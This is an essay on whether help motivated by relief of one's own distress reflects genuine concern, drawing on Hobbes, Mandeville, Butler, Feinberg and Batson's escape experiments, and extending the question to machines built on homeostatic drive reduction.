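# Does Helping to Relieve One's Own Distress Count as Genuine Concern? Batson's Experiments and Machines Built on Homeostasis

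## The puzzle of helping to ease one's own distress

People often make sacrifices to help others, and philosophers since Plato have disagreed about why. Psychological egoists hold that everyone's final aim is some good of their own. Defenders of altruism hold that people at least sometimes want another person's good for itself. Since the twentieth century, social psychologists have tried to settle the question by experiment. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and helping can make the unpleasantness stop. According to one form of egoism, people help in order to get this relief. Some researchers now propose machines that would help others through a similar mechanism, and the same question applies to these machines.

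In *A Brief Life of Thomas Hobbes, 1588-1679*, the antiquary John Aubrey writes that a poor and infirm old man begged from the philosopher on the Strand in London. Hobbes looked at him with pity and gave him sixpence. Jasper Mayne, a clergyman standing by, asked whether Hobbes would have done this if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes. When Mayne asked why, Hobbes answered that it had pained him to think of the old man's misery, and that now the alms, "giving him some relief, doth also ease me".

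Aubrey presents the story as an example of Hobbes's charity, alongside his kindness to his relations, and seems to have seen nothing selfish in it. But in *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote, "No man giveth but with intention of good to himself." *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised by Doris, Stich, Walmsley and Schulz in March 2025, quotes this line as the famous expression of egoism.

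Hobbes's answer to Mayne, though, can be read in two ways. Perhaps he gave the beggar sixpence to relieve his own pain. Or perhaps he wanted the old man to be less miserable, and felt better once the man was. The word "also" slightly favours the second reading, but Hobbes offered his own ease as the *reason* for giving, which favours the first. Mayne's question raises a third possible motive, obedience to God. Someone who gives alms purely because God commands it seeks neither his own good nor the beggar's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if people have such motives, egoism is false, but this doesn't show that they care about beggars.

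Bernard Mandeville, a physician and satirist, argued much more forcefully for the selfish reading in "An Enquiry into the Origin of Moral Virtue", published in *The Fable of the Bees* in 1714 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bernard Mandeville*). He was answering readers who objected that some people do good in secret and want no applause for it. He replied that nobody can judge an act without knowing its motive. He considered pity a poor motive to boast of, since it is a frailty of our nature, like anger or fear, and has corrupted judges as well as helped the needy. In the example philosophers remember, someone snatches up an innocent baby that is about to drop into the fire. Mandeville saw no merit in this. He argued that the infant benefited but "we only obliged our selves", because watching it fall without trying to prevent it would have caused us pain, which self-preservation compelled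 us to avoid.

Mandeville treats two separate claims as one here. The first is that a person who acts on pity deserves no credit, having merely indulged a passion that happened to do good. The second is about whom the rescue was for. A mother who pulls her child from the fire may deserve no special praise, since she could hardly have done otherwise, and still have wanted only to save the child. Only the second claim matters to the dispute between egoism and altruism.

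Hobbes gave his sixpence to end a pain he already felt, while the rescuer acts before feeling any. An egoist therefore has to count the pains people foresee as well as those they feel in order to explain the fastest and most impressive rescues.

The puzzle is whether the helper wanted the other person's good for its own sake (genuine concern) or as a means of ending his own distress (relief-seeking). Nobody disputes that the old man got his sixpence or that the infant survived. Both sides can also agree that the helper felt better afterwards, so that fact doesn't settle the question. Adam Smith, who believed in altruism, allowed that a man gets something from other people's happiness, namely "the pleasure of seeing it", but he did not conclude that people care about one another for the sake of that pleasure.

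### Four responses to a crying child

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "empathy". The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into". Before that, people commonly spoke of "sympathy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy. Writers have since used "empathy" for several different things. The social psychologist Daniel Batson, in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, means a feeling *for* another person. The primatologist Frans de Waal, who debated with him in the comments on that essay, means roughly feeling *as* the other feels. It is safer to avoid the word where possible and name the responses separately.

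Suppose a small boy in a clinic waiting room starts to cry because a nurse is about to give him an injection. A man with a newspaper is sitting opposite him.

The man's face tightens and his mood drops before he has worked out what is wrong. A baby in a pram beside him begins to wail too. This is **emotional contagion**, which means catching another's feeling, with or without any thought of that person's good. The baby is the clearer example because it presumably has no view about the boy's welfare. *The Nature of Empathy* distinguishes such automatic, "contagious" reactions from conscious, motivated ones.

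As the crying goes on, the man grows tense. He finds the noise hard to bear, wonders whether people expect him to do something, and wishes it would stop. This is **personal distress**, self-directed upset caused by another's trouble. Alarm and anxiety are typical forms. Personal distress need not match what the other person feels. The boy is afraid of a needle, while the man is rattled without being afraid of anything in particular.

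He may also feel sorry for the boy. **Empathic concern** is a feeling such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness directed at someone in need. Batson adds that the feeling is congruent with how the other person seems to be faring, so it is unpleasant when they seem to be doing badly. It does not have to be the same unpleasant feeling that they have. One can feel for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings to share.

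Empathic concern can itself be painful, which makes the puzzle harder. Concern differs from personal distress in being directed at the other person, but people describe both with the same words. A man who says that he was "upset" by the crying may have been upset for the boy or for himself. Hobbes's "pain" at the old man's condition is ambiguous in the same way. Even if the pain was tender and directed at the beggar, an egoist can still maintain that Hobbes gave the sixpence to relieve it.

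In the remaining response, **perspective taking**, the man imagines the boy's situation. Batson distinguishes two ways of doing this. The man can imagine how the boy feels, given that the boy is four years old and does not know how long the needle will hurt. Or he can imagine how he himself would feel in the boy's chair. He might imagine being bored, since he has had dozens of injections. Imagining oneself in the other's place is useful when one knows little about the other person, but Batson thinks it an unreliable route to concern, because people get absorbed in their own reactions and stop attending to the person in need. Neither kind of imagining amounts to goodwill, since a chess player imagines his opponent's thoughts in order to beat him.

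De Waal doubted that self-oriented and other-oriented responses separate so cleanly. He held that empathy is almost always both at once, because the other's situation becomes partly one's own, and that concern is a later layer over an older core of automatic emotional sharing. Batson replied with the examples of an unconscious accident victim and a friend who reports that she has just lost her job. One can be concerned for either without feeling what they feel. These examples seem to show that concern does not need shared feeling *on each occasion*, but they leave open whether a creature that had never shared anyone's feelings could have come to feel concern in the first place.

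Suppose the man folds his newspaper into a boat and gives it to the boy, who stops crying. Contagion, distress and concern could each have motivated the man, and perspective taking would have helped him think of a boat. Someone who saw only this act could not tell which of the three motivated him.

### Homeostasis, set point and drive

Mandeville's argument rests on the general view, as *Parental Affection and Self Interest* summarises it, that human passions work to maintain the individual's life and well-being and are therefore self-serving. That inference is open to question, but the idea that passions maintain the individual is close to one that physiologists and engineers use every day.

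**Homeostasis** means keeping internal variables, such as energy or temperature, within the range that a system needs to go on working. The preferred value of a variable is its **set point**. A thermostat is the plainest illustration, if one treats the heated room as the inside of the system. The owner sets it to 20 °C. When the room cools to 17 °C the thermostat switches the heating on, and when the room is back at 20 °C it switches the heating off. **Drive** is a number for how far the internal variables are from their set points. With a single variable one can simply take the size of the gap:

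drive = |set point − current value|

The drive is 3 at 17 °C, 0 at 20 °C, and 3 again at 23 °C. This thermostat can only heat, so it cannot reduce the drive at 23 °C.

Hunger works the same way, with more parts. An animal constantly burns energy, so its reserves fall below their set point and its drive rises. It looks for food and eats, and the drive falls. Its body also has to regulate water and temperature, so a single measure of drive has to combine the gaps between all these levels and their set points. A cold, hungry animal therefore has a higher drive than an equally hungry animal that is warm. Animals can also act before a deficit arises. Hobbes gave alms the way a hungry man eats, while Mandeville's rescuer is more like a traveller who eats before a long journey because he knows he will be hungry later.

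Drive is only a number, unlike hunger, which is felt. Nobody thinks a thermostat suffers when the room is at 17 °C. Calling a machine "distressed" when its drive is high is therefore a figure of speech until someone gives a reason to take it literally.

Batson, who believes in altruism, describes motives, including altruistic ones, in terms very similar to drive reduction, as forces towards removing a discrepancy between one's current state and some valued state. The valued state can be that the boy is no longer frightened, and the discrepancy is then that he still is. So whether a motive that works by reducing a drive is selfish depends on *which variable* has the set point.

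A variation on the thermostat shows the difference. If a thermostat controls a heater in the flat next door and its sensor is also there, the heater runs until the neighbour's flat is warm. If the sensor is instead on this side of a thin wall, the heater may still warm the neighbour, but only because cold coming through the wall lowers the reading here. Insulating the wall would also switch the heater off, even if the neighbour's flat were still cold. In ordinary winter weather, the neighbour might never notice which side the sensor was on.

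Hobbes's puzzle is harder to escape with machines that help through self-regulation. Designers build such a machine so that another agent's drive raises its own, and it helps because helping lowers its own drive. One can always suspect that Hobbes had a kinder motive behind the one he reported, but anyone with access to the machine's program can see that it works to reduce its own drive.

### What would count as an answer

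Batson defends the **empathy-altruism hypothesis**, which is that empathic concern produces a desire for the other person's good for its own sake. In two rival explanations, people help to relieve their own distress. According to **aversive-arousal reduction**, they help to end the unpleasant arousal that another's suffering causes them. According to **negative-state relief**, they help because helping lifts their sadness, which other pleasant events could also lift.

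Egoists can also explain helping by fear of blame or hope of praise, including praise from oneself. Pity does not explain why some people do good in secret for no motive but the love of goodness, so Mandeville said they take pleasure in contemplating their own worth.

Showing that people who feel for a sufferer are more likely to help him would not settle which of these explanations is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, all of them are compatible with that finding, because each offers its own account of why the feeling leads to the help. An investigator needs a situation that separates the other's good from the helper's relief. Would the man in the waiting room still have folded the boat if he could have had his peace and quiet without comforting the boy? Would he have gone back to his newspaper if his nerves had settled while the boy was still crying?

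Hobbes's claim in *Leviathan* covers every voluntary act, so one clear case of genuine concern would refute it, but no number of people seeking their own relief would prove it. A clear case is hard to establish because an investigator has to rule out each plausible selfish explanation, and somebody may always think of another. Batson calls this the "open set" problem. He accepts that any conclusion in favour of altruism must remain provisional, though he thinks new rival explanations become less likely as the evidence grows more extensive and varied.

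## What makes concern for another genuine

Most philosophers who argue about egoism share a view of how people come to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard account. It starts from the fact that people want some things only as a means to other things. Whether Hobbes cared about the beggar depends on which of his desires he had only as a means to satisfying another.

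### How one desire leads to another

On the standard account, practical reasoning is a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce or sustain another desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street comes to want to go there. That desire can combine with another belief to produce a third desire, and so on until she wants to do something simple enough that she just does it, such as standing up. The desires produced this way are **instrumental desires**, which she has because she thinks satisfying them will lead to something else she wants. Not all desires can be instrumental, or the chain would run in a circle or go back for ever. The desires that don't come from practical reasoning are **ultimate desires**, and people want their objects for their own sake. Genuine concern is an ultimate desire for another's good.

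Suppose that two men visit the clinic on different days, that each finds the same small boy crying about the same injection, and that each folds his newspaper into a boat. One of them is a relief-seeker. Spelt out more fully than anybody would spell it out in his head, his reasoning goes like this:

1. He wants to stop feeling on edge.
2. He believes that he will be on edge for as long as the boy cries, so he wants the crying to stop.
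3. He believes that the boy will stop crying if he cheers up, so he wants the boy to cheer up.
4. He believes that a paper boat would cheer the boy up, so he wants to give him one.
5. He has a newspaper and knows how to fold it, so he wants to fold it, and does.

The other man cares about the boy:

1. He wants the boy not to be frightened.
2. He believes that the boy will forget the needle if he has something to play with, so he wants to give him a toy.
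3. He believes that a paper boat would do, so he wants to give him one.
4. He has a newspaper and knows how to fold it, so he wants to fold it, and does.

The relief-seeker sincerely wants the boy to cheer up, but he wants it because he believes he will be on edge for as long as the boy cries. If he puts in earplugs, he no longer believes this, so he has no reason to want the crying to stop or to want the boat. The carer still wants the boy not to be frightened when he has earplugs in, though perhaps less vividly. Batson built his experiments on escape around changes of this kind.

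People may be wrong about their own motives. Someone who helped a boy to relieve his own distress might sincerely believe that he did it only for the boy. In *Psychological Egoism* (1978), the philosopher Joel Feinberg conceded that an egoist who appeals to self-deception makes no logical mistake. People often do deceive themselves about their motives, but the egoist would need a great deal of evidence to show that they always do so when they believe they are acting for others, and Feinberg thought that nobody had it.

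Some researchers use a less demanding test, which Clavien and Chapuisat call "preference altruism". Under this test, an act is altruistic if it results from a preference for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this preference may be instrumental. Both men would pass, since helping cost each of them a newspaper. The test may be enough for an economist to predict who will give what to whom, but it doesn't resolve the puzzle about Hobbes.

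### Why feeling better proves nothing

A man who comforts a crying boy may feel better once the crying stops, whether he acted for the boy's sake or his own. Batson and his colleagues dealt with this in a 1981 paper by separating the goal of helping from its unintended by-products. Help is egoistic if the helper's goal is to increase his own welfare, and altruistic if his goal is to increase the other person's. Someone who helps for the other's sake may still benefit, and may even relieve his own distress, as long as the benefit is a by-product.

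The carer's relief can be unintended even if he knows that he will feel better once the boy is happy. Feinberg borrows an example from William James, in which an ocean liner consumes coal all the way across the Atlantic. The captain knows before leaving port that it will, but nobody concludes that the purpose of the voyage is to consume coal.

The relief-seeker feels better because he has got what he was ultimately after, while the carer feels better because people are usually pleased when they get what they want. Since both explanations predict the same good feeling, observing it gives no reason to prefer either. Finding a helper who felt no better would not help much, since people are often disappointed when they get what they were after, and a relief-seeker might have misjudged what would calm him.

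Two verbal confusions make the good feeling that comes from helping look more important than it is. The first is the argument that because I always act on my own desires, I am always after something for myself. Feinberg replies that a motive is selfish because of what it aims at, not because of whose it is. Otherwise an act could be unselfish only if the agent had no motive for doing it. The second confuses two meanings of "satisfaction". A desire can be satisfied in the sense that what someone wanted happens, or in the sense that the person feels content. A man's desire for his grandchildren to prosper after his death can be satisfied without his feeling anything.

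### Mixed motives

Most people in the waiting room would want both to comfort the boy and to end the noise. The standard account allows this, because two ultimate desires can lead to the same act. Either desire alone might have been enough to make the man fold the boat, or he might have needed both. Egoism is false in both cases, because it rules out even a weak ultimate desire for the boy's good. The difference between the cases would matter more to someone deciding whether to leave a child with him.

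The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson allow for such mixtures in *Unto Others* (1998). The philosopher Brunero quotes their definition of an instrumental desire as a desire for something that a person wants *solely* as a means to something else. One can want a child to be happy for the child's sake and also because happy children are quieter. So an egoist who shows that a helper wanted relief hasn't yet shown that the helper wanted nothing else. A concern can also be genuine without being strong. The carer might be concerned for the boy but still leave him to cry because the carer has a bad back and can't face getting up.

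Some desires are hard to classify as egoistic or altruistic. Stich and colleagues (2010) give the example of wanting to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering. If a nurse got to the boy first with a better toy, a man with this sort of desire would be disappointed, even though the boy was happy. His desire is about both the boy and himself. They conclude that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague, which seems right. Hobbes's case is still clear, though, because wanting one's own pain to stop is plainly self-interested and wanting the old man's misery to stop is not.

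### Duty, norms and revenge

A third man might fold a boat because he thinks that adults ought to comfort frightened children. He isn't doing it to get some quiet, and he has no particular feeling for the boy. If his ultimate goal is to do what he ought to do, his motive is neither selfish nor altruistic. Batson calls this **principlism**, motivation whose ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle, such as fairness or the greatest good of the greatest number. In 2011 he wrote that he knew of no clear evidence either that people ever have such an ultimate goal or that they don't.

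The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Batson's conclusion that altruism exists. The moral principles philosophers discuss are a small part of what people follow. Every culture has norms about greetings, queues, gifts and guests, and Sripada and Stich (2006) proposed that people have ultimate desires to comply with the norms they have learned. A passenger may give up his seat to an old woman because it is the norm, without caring whether her legs hurt or fearing that anyone will glare at him. To show that he acted from genuine concern, a defender of altruism has to rule out this explanation as well as the selfish ones, and according to the encyclopedia, defenders have not begun to do so.

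Whether a dutiful person is an egoist also depends on their ultimate motive. Someone who obeys God's commandments only to stay out of hell is an egoist, at least as far as that act goes, unlike someone who wants to obey for its own sake. Mayne's question to Hobbes didn't distinguish between these motives.

A minority of philosophers, including Thomas Schramme (2017), use "altruism" for the moral point of view in general. The dutiful man would be an altruist in this sense, but the boy's good is still not what he ultimately wants.

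Revenge falls outside both categories for another reason. Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop whose *Fifteen Sermons* appeared in 1726, observed that people who want revenge want another person to come to harm. This isn't a desire for the other person's well-being, and people often sacrifice their own well-being to pursue it. Feinberg thought that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others about as often as to help them, and he reports that Butler was sorry people weren't *more* selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* treat whether anyone wants another's harm for its own sake as a harder question. An egoist can always suggest that the avenger wants the pleasure of revenge, or relief from the bitterness of going without it. The case of Hobbes and the beggar raises the same puzzle about helping.

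Some help may involve no ultimate desire at all. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that people have a habitual system, which repeats actions that were rewarded in their own past, and a "Pavlovian" one, which produces responses that benefited their ancestors, as well as a system that pursues goals. Someone who has held doors open for forty years may hold one open without wanting anything from it. If some helping were habit of this sort and all the rest were self-interested, egoism and altruism would both be false. Ruling out relief-seeking in some case would therefore not be enough to show genuine concern.

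### Butler's stone and Lincoln's pigs

Many philosophers have thought they could refute egoism without an experiment, by examining where the helper's good feeling comes from. In the best-known argument, Butler held that people take pleasure in particular things because they have an appetite for them. Without such appetites, he wrote, there could be no delight "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone". So people must want something besides pleasure to feel any pleasure.

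Feinberg applies the same reasoning to a story about Abraham Lincoln, which he warns may be apocryphal. Lincoln told a fellow passenger in a coach that selfishness lies behind every good deed. The passenger was disputing this as they crossed a bridge over a slough, where an old sow was making a terrible noise because her pigs had got into the mud and were about to drown. Lincoln had the driver stop, ran back, and lifted the pigs onto the bank. When the passenger asked where selfishness came into that, Lincoln said it was the very essence of selfishness, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying over her pigs.

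Feinberg thinks that this answer refutes itself. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Lincoln got peace of mind from rescuing the pigs.
2. Rescuing the pigs could give him peace of mind only if he already wanted them to be safe.
3. So he already wanted them to be safe.
4. His peace of mind depended on this desire, so he can't have had the desire for the sake of peace of mind.
5. So he wanted the pigs to be safe for its own sake, and egoism is false.

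Feinberg argues that helping the pigs could not have pleased Lincoln if he had cared nothing for them. He supports this with an imaginary man called Jones, who wants only to be happy. Jones has no curiosity, is bored by mountains, novels, baseball, politics and conversation, and isn't troubled by the misery of millions of people. It is hard to think of anything that would make him happy, because people mostly become happy by getting other things they want. Since some people are happy, Feinberg infers that they must strongly desire something besides their own happiness.

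The example of Jones is persuasive, and the argument has convinced many people. But it has weak points at steps 2 and 4, and the one at step 2 matters more for the question about relief.

### Sober's objection

Sober (1992), in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone*, objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Hedonism is the kind of egoism on which people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. A hedonist can agree that Lincoln wanted the pigs to be safe, but would add that he wanted this as a means to his own pleasure or the absence of pain.

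Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, explains the gap in this argument. Butler is right, at least in some cases, that a desire has to come before the pleasure of satisfying it, but the *expectation* of that pleasure can come before the desire. On the hedonist's account, Lincoln saw the pigs, foresaw a miserable day if he left them there, and for that reason came to want them out of the mud. His desire came before the peace of mind he got from freeing them, as Feinberg requires, but it was still instrumental.

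In 1751, long before Sober pointed out this gap, the Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close it. He argued that if I have no desire to do a kind deed, doing it won't gratify me, so I can't expect gratification before I have the desire. Tilley replies that people can expect pleasure from something before they want it, because a person they trust has told them about it or because it resembles things they have enjoyed before. A man who has never wanted to help in a soup kitchen might hear from his sister that it is the happiest part of her week, and begin to want to go. Tilley also considers a weaker version of Kames's argument, in which people can't have *strong evidence* that a thing will please them until they want it. This fails for much the same reason, since long experience of similar things can be very strong evidence. Lincoln, for example, had presumably passed suffering animals before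 and would have known how he felt for the rest of the day.

A more stubborn hedonist might deny even that Lincoln wanted the pigs to be safe. According to what Tilley calls reductive hedonism, people who say they want a new watch really want only the pleasure they connect with owning one. A reductive hedonist will say that Lincoln wanted only the peace of mind he connected with the pigs' safety, and that Feinberg begs the question by describing him in any other way. Tilley agrees that Butler's argument can't refute this view without assuming its own conclusion. But hardly anybody seems to hold the view, and most people will find it more natural to say that Lincoln wanted the pigs to be safe.

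Tilley thinks Butler's premise is still useful because, if it is true, it blocks a tempting, non-deductive inference to the conclusion that people ultimately want only pleasure. It is also useful against Lincoln, because if peace of mind is what someone would feel on getting something he wanted for its own sake, Lincoln's peace of mind doesn't support his claim that he was being selfish. Butler's argument therefore gives an altruist a good defence against one bad argument for egoism, but it doesn't show that egoism is false.

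### Distress without concern

The argument has a further problem when the helper wants relief rather than pleasure. Step 2 was that rescuing the pigs could give Lincoln peace of mind only if he already wanted them to be safe. But relief doesn't generally depend on a prior desire for the thing that brings it. Aspirin relieves a man's headache even if he had no prior desire for aspirin.

Suppose a baby's crying distresses a passenger sitting two rows ahead on a night flight. He may have no wish for the baby's good, and might even dislike it, but he is enormously relieved when it falls asleep. If he got it to sleep by jingling his keys, then he helped it (supposing that it liked the keys) and got relief by helping, without ever caring about the baby. Jones could have done the same. He has hardly anything to take pleasure in, but there is plenty he would want to escape. Feinberg describes him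 as a man to whom the sun is only a cause of sunburn, and even such a man would want to get out of the sun.

So Feinberg's reasoning works better for some kinds of distress than for others. A mother's anguish about her sick child seems to presuppose that she wants the child to get well, but the passenger's frayed nerves don't presuppose any such desire.

The German philosopher Max Scheler drew a similar line between *infection* by a feeling and *fellow-feeling* in *The Nature of Sympathy*, first published in 1913. In infection, or emotional contagion, someone who walks into a cheerful pub may find his own mood rising without thinking about why the others are cheerful or being glad for them. In fellow-feeling, a person understands that someone else is suffering, and his feeling is about that suffering. Scheler noticed that people sometimes seek infection out. A gloomy man may want cheerful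 faces around him to lift his own mood, but this doesn't mean he shares in anyone else's joy. Understanding another's feeling isn't enough for fellow-feeling, because a cruel man has to understand his victim's pain to enjoy it.

Lincoln doesn't seem to have merely caught the sow's distress. Her noise was terrible, but the coach was already climbing the hill, and in a minute or two he would no longer have heard her. He said the thought of her worrying over the pigs would have troubled him all day. This looks more like fellow-feeling than like the passenger's frayed nerves. But a thought can also trouble someone who feels no concern. Someone who sees a gruesome photograph may be unable to get it out of his head for days and want only to forget it.

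In another version of the story, there is a single pig stuck in the mud, and Lincoln rides past because he is wearing new clothes. After two miles he still can't stop thinking about the pig, so he goes back and pulls it out, badly damaging his clothes. At first he thinks he acted from pure benevolence, but then he decides he did it to be rid of a pain. An egoist will prefer this version because Lincoln put his clothes first until remembering the pig became unpleasant. But he could also have cared about the pig from the start, though not quite enough to stop until he had thought about it for two miles. It would be more useful to know whether he would have been content to forget the pig. If he only wanted to be rid of the pain, a conversation that took his mind off the pig would have satisfied him as much as rescuing it.

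Suppose, though, that Feinberg is right about where Lincoln's distress came from, and that Lincoln was upset because he cared about the pigs for their own sake. This would refute egoism, which denies that anyone has such cares, but it wouldn't show that he rescued the pigs out of concern for them. A person can have genuine concern for another and still act from a different motive. A father who lies awake worrying about his son may take a sleeping pill. He worries because he loves the boy, but he takes the pill in order to sleep. Likewise, Lincoln might have loved the pigs and pulled them out of the mud just to settle his nerves.

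Lincoln's testimony is weak evidence here, because in the coach he was defending a theory and his companion had just raised what looked like an excellent counterexample.

### De Waal's complaint about the word "selfish"

In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), Frans de Waal argued that empathy is so effective at causing help because it gives an individual an emotional stake in another's welfare, so the helper naturally feels better when the other does. In his view, calling this kind of help selfish makes the word meaningless. It would no longer distinguish a man who comforts a crying child from one who steps over it.

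This seems right as a point about English. A selfish person pursues his own advantage and neglects other people. Nobody who watched Lincoln wade into a slough to help a sow would have called him selfish, and his reply in the coach is funny because "selfish" is so out of place.

An egoist can concede that helping to relieve one's own distress isn't selfish and still hold that people ultimately act for their own benefit. Eating lunch isn't selfish either, yet people mostly eat lunch for their own sake. The relief-seeker in the waiting room needn't be selfish in the ordinary sense to have his own comfort as his ultimate aim, and he would lose his reason to help the boy if someone gave him earplugs. "An emotional stake in another's welfare" could describe him or someone who cares about the boy for the boy's sake. An investor and a mother both have a stake in another's welfare, but the investor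 sells his shares when he finds a better use for the money, while the mother doesn't give up her child for something better.

De Waal might answer that apes and small children seldom have anything like earplugs to block out another's distress. If helping has usually been the best way to end the distress that another's trouble causes, then someone explaining how animals came to help one another may not need to know which desire was ultimate. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the helper's concern is genuine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey (2016) takes de Waal to be using "altruism" in an undemanding sense, which requires only that the recipient benefit, even if the helper bears no cost. In that sense, both men in the waiting room are altruists, and so is the passenger who jingles his keys at the baby so that he can sleep.

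## Escape from distress and the ease-of-escape experiments

The passenger who jingled his keys at a crying baby could have moved to the back of the plane instead. If he only wanted relief, that would have worked as well as earplugs. In his best-known experiments, Batson gave people a chance to get away from someone who was suffering and counted how many helped anyway.

Batson was testing aversive-arousal reduction, the explanation that people help others to relieve their own distress. The social psychologist Jane Allyn Piliavin and her colleagues had developed an account of this kind, largely to explain how bystanders behave in emergencies. *Distress and empathy*, a review of the early evidence, compares the motive to the "tension reduction" of Clark Hull, a psychologist who explained behaviour in terms of drives.

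Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, break the process into steps:

1. Someone notices that another person is in need.
2. This makes him distressed, anxious or uneasy.
3. He wants the feeling to stop.
4. He compares the ways of stopping it, weighing the relief against what each would cost him in pain, time, money and so on.
5. He takes the best one, or does nothing if they all cost more than the relief is worth.

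At step 4 he can help, let somebody else help, or get away. If he helps, the help has to work, because continued suffering will keep upsetting him. For somebody who helps to win praise, having tried is often enough. Someone with genuine concern may also consider how much helping demands of him and look for the least demanding way to do it, but getting away isn't one of his options, because it does nothing for the person in need.

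The developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman wrote that "helping the victim is usually the best way to get rid of the source" of the distress. The experiments include a condition in which leaving is an easier way than helping to relieve one's own distress.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Batson and Shaw explain their method with a story. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to her co-worker Frank, who is homely but well off. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. Then she receives two tickets from her father, and walks coolly past Frank to invite John. Her attention in the morning fit either motive, but the tickets let her go to the concert without Frank, so passing him over showed that she had wanted the concert.

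An easy escape is meant to do for the helper what the tickets did for Suzie. It lets him have his relief without helping. The experimenters vary two things at once, how easily people can escape and how much empathic concern they feel, which gives four groups. (Batson calls empathic concern simply "empathy", so psychologists know this as the escape-by-empathy design.) If people help in order to reduce their own arousal, the amount of helping should look like this:

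| Aversive-arousal reduction | Low concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | Low | Low |
| Difficult escape | High | High |

If people help only to relieve their own distress, most of those who can easily leave will do so, however sorry they feel, because leaving is the easiest way to end the unpleasant feeling. Batson and Shaw add that the drop in helping might be even larger among people who feel more concern, presumably because they have more distress to escape.

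The empathy-altruism hypothesis gives a different table:

| Empathy-altruism hypothesis | Low concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | Low | High |
| Difficult escape | High | High |

The left-hand column is the same as before. Batson's hypothesis is only about empathic concern, so he too expects people who are merely upset to leave when they can. The tables differ in only one cell, the one for people who feel a lot of concern and can easily leave. The low-concern groups are still a useful check. If they helped just as much when leaving was easy as when it was hard, we would suspect that leaving didn't bring much relief, and we could then conclude very little from the high-concern group's behaviour.

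### Elaine and the electric shocks

The first experiment in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (Batson and colleagues, 1981) had 44 participants, all women, in four groups of eleven. Each believed she would watch another student work under unpleasant conditions and report her impressions.

Some weeks earlier, the participant had filled in a questionnaire about her values and interests. The experimenter now gave her one supposedly completed by the other student, Elaine. Elaine's answers made her seem very similar to half of the women and very different from the other half. The experimenters varied concern this way because people tend to feel more concern for those who resemble them.

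The experimenter also told each woman what would happen later. In the difficult-escape groups, she would have to keep watching if she didn't help, while in the easy-escape groups she would be free to go.

The participant then watched Elaine on what she believed was closed-circuit television. It was a recording, and Elaine was working for the experimenters. Elaine received electric shocks at random intervals as she tried to do her task, and they plainly hurt. After the second trial, she told Martha, the assistant, that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive even to mild shocks. Martha suggested that the observer might be willing to change places, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would. If she refused, she either had to watch eight more trials or could leave, depending on her group.

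The paper reports the proportion of women in each group who agreed to take Elaine's place. With eleven women to a group, it is easy to turn these back into people:

| | Elaine seems dissimilar | Elaine seems similar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 2 of 11 (.18) | 10 of 11 (.91) |
| Difficult escape | 7 of 11 (.64) | 9 of 11 (.82) |

These results match the second table of predictions, in which helping is low in one cell and high in the other three. Among the women who could leave, most did so when Elaine seemed unlike them, while all but one offered to take the shocks when she seemed like them.

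Some of these differences are better supported than others. Among women who could leave easily, ten out of eleven helped a similar Elaine, while two out of eleven helped a dissimilar one. If similarity made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided only about twice in a thousand tries (Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Even if three of the ten had not helped, seven would have helped a similar Elaine, compared with two who helped a dissimilar one.

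The effect of escape on the women who saw a dissimilar Elaine is less certain. With eleven women in each group, chance would produce a difference as large as two against seven about eight times in a hundred. Both hypotheses predict a difference in this direction, so there's no special reason to doubt the effect, but groups this small couldn't have established it alone.

In the right-hand column, one more woman helped when she could easily leave than when she couldn't, but groups of eleven are too small to rule out a sizeable drop in helping under easy escape. A conventional 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 40 percentage points more helping under easy escape to about 22 points less. So it's possible that about a fifth of people in this position would help only because they couldn't get away. That would matter for estimating how common relief-seeking is, but it does little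 to support universal egoism, which must also find a selfish motive for everyone who helped when they could have got relief by going home.

### Is it the concern that makes the difference?

Making Elaine similar to the women probably increased their distress as well as their concern. In an experiment by Dennis Krebs (1975), people who watched someone like themselves undergo pain were more willing to make sacrifices to help, but they also showed more bodily arousal and felt worse while they waited for the pain to begin. If similarity also made the women more distressed, the result is harder to explain by aversive-arousal reduction, since more distressed people should have been keener to leave. It is also harder to tell which feeling led them to help.

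In the second experiment of the 1981 paper, Batson and his colleagues tried to separate the two feelings without changing anything about Elaine. They gave 48 women a placebo, which they presented as a drug, and told half of them that its side effect was a feeling of warmth and sensitivity and the other half that it was uneasiness. All the women then watched Elaine, who presumably stirred both feelings in most of them.

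A woman who expected the pill to make her feel tender would attribute her tenderness to it and take her remaining unease to be her real reaction to Elaine. A woman who expected the pill to make her uneasy would conclude that she mostly felt concern for Elaine. Psychologists call this misattribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same pattern of helping as before. Women who thought they were mainly distressed were less likely to help if they could leave, while women who thought they were mainly concerned helped whether they could leave or not.

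The method is clever because everyone saw the same victim and took the same pill. But it works by changing what people think they feel. An egoist might say that a woman who has just concluded that she feels great tenderness for Elaine would be embarrassed to walk out on her. That objection is about blame, from oneself or from others, rather than arousal, and Batson tested it separately.

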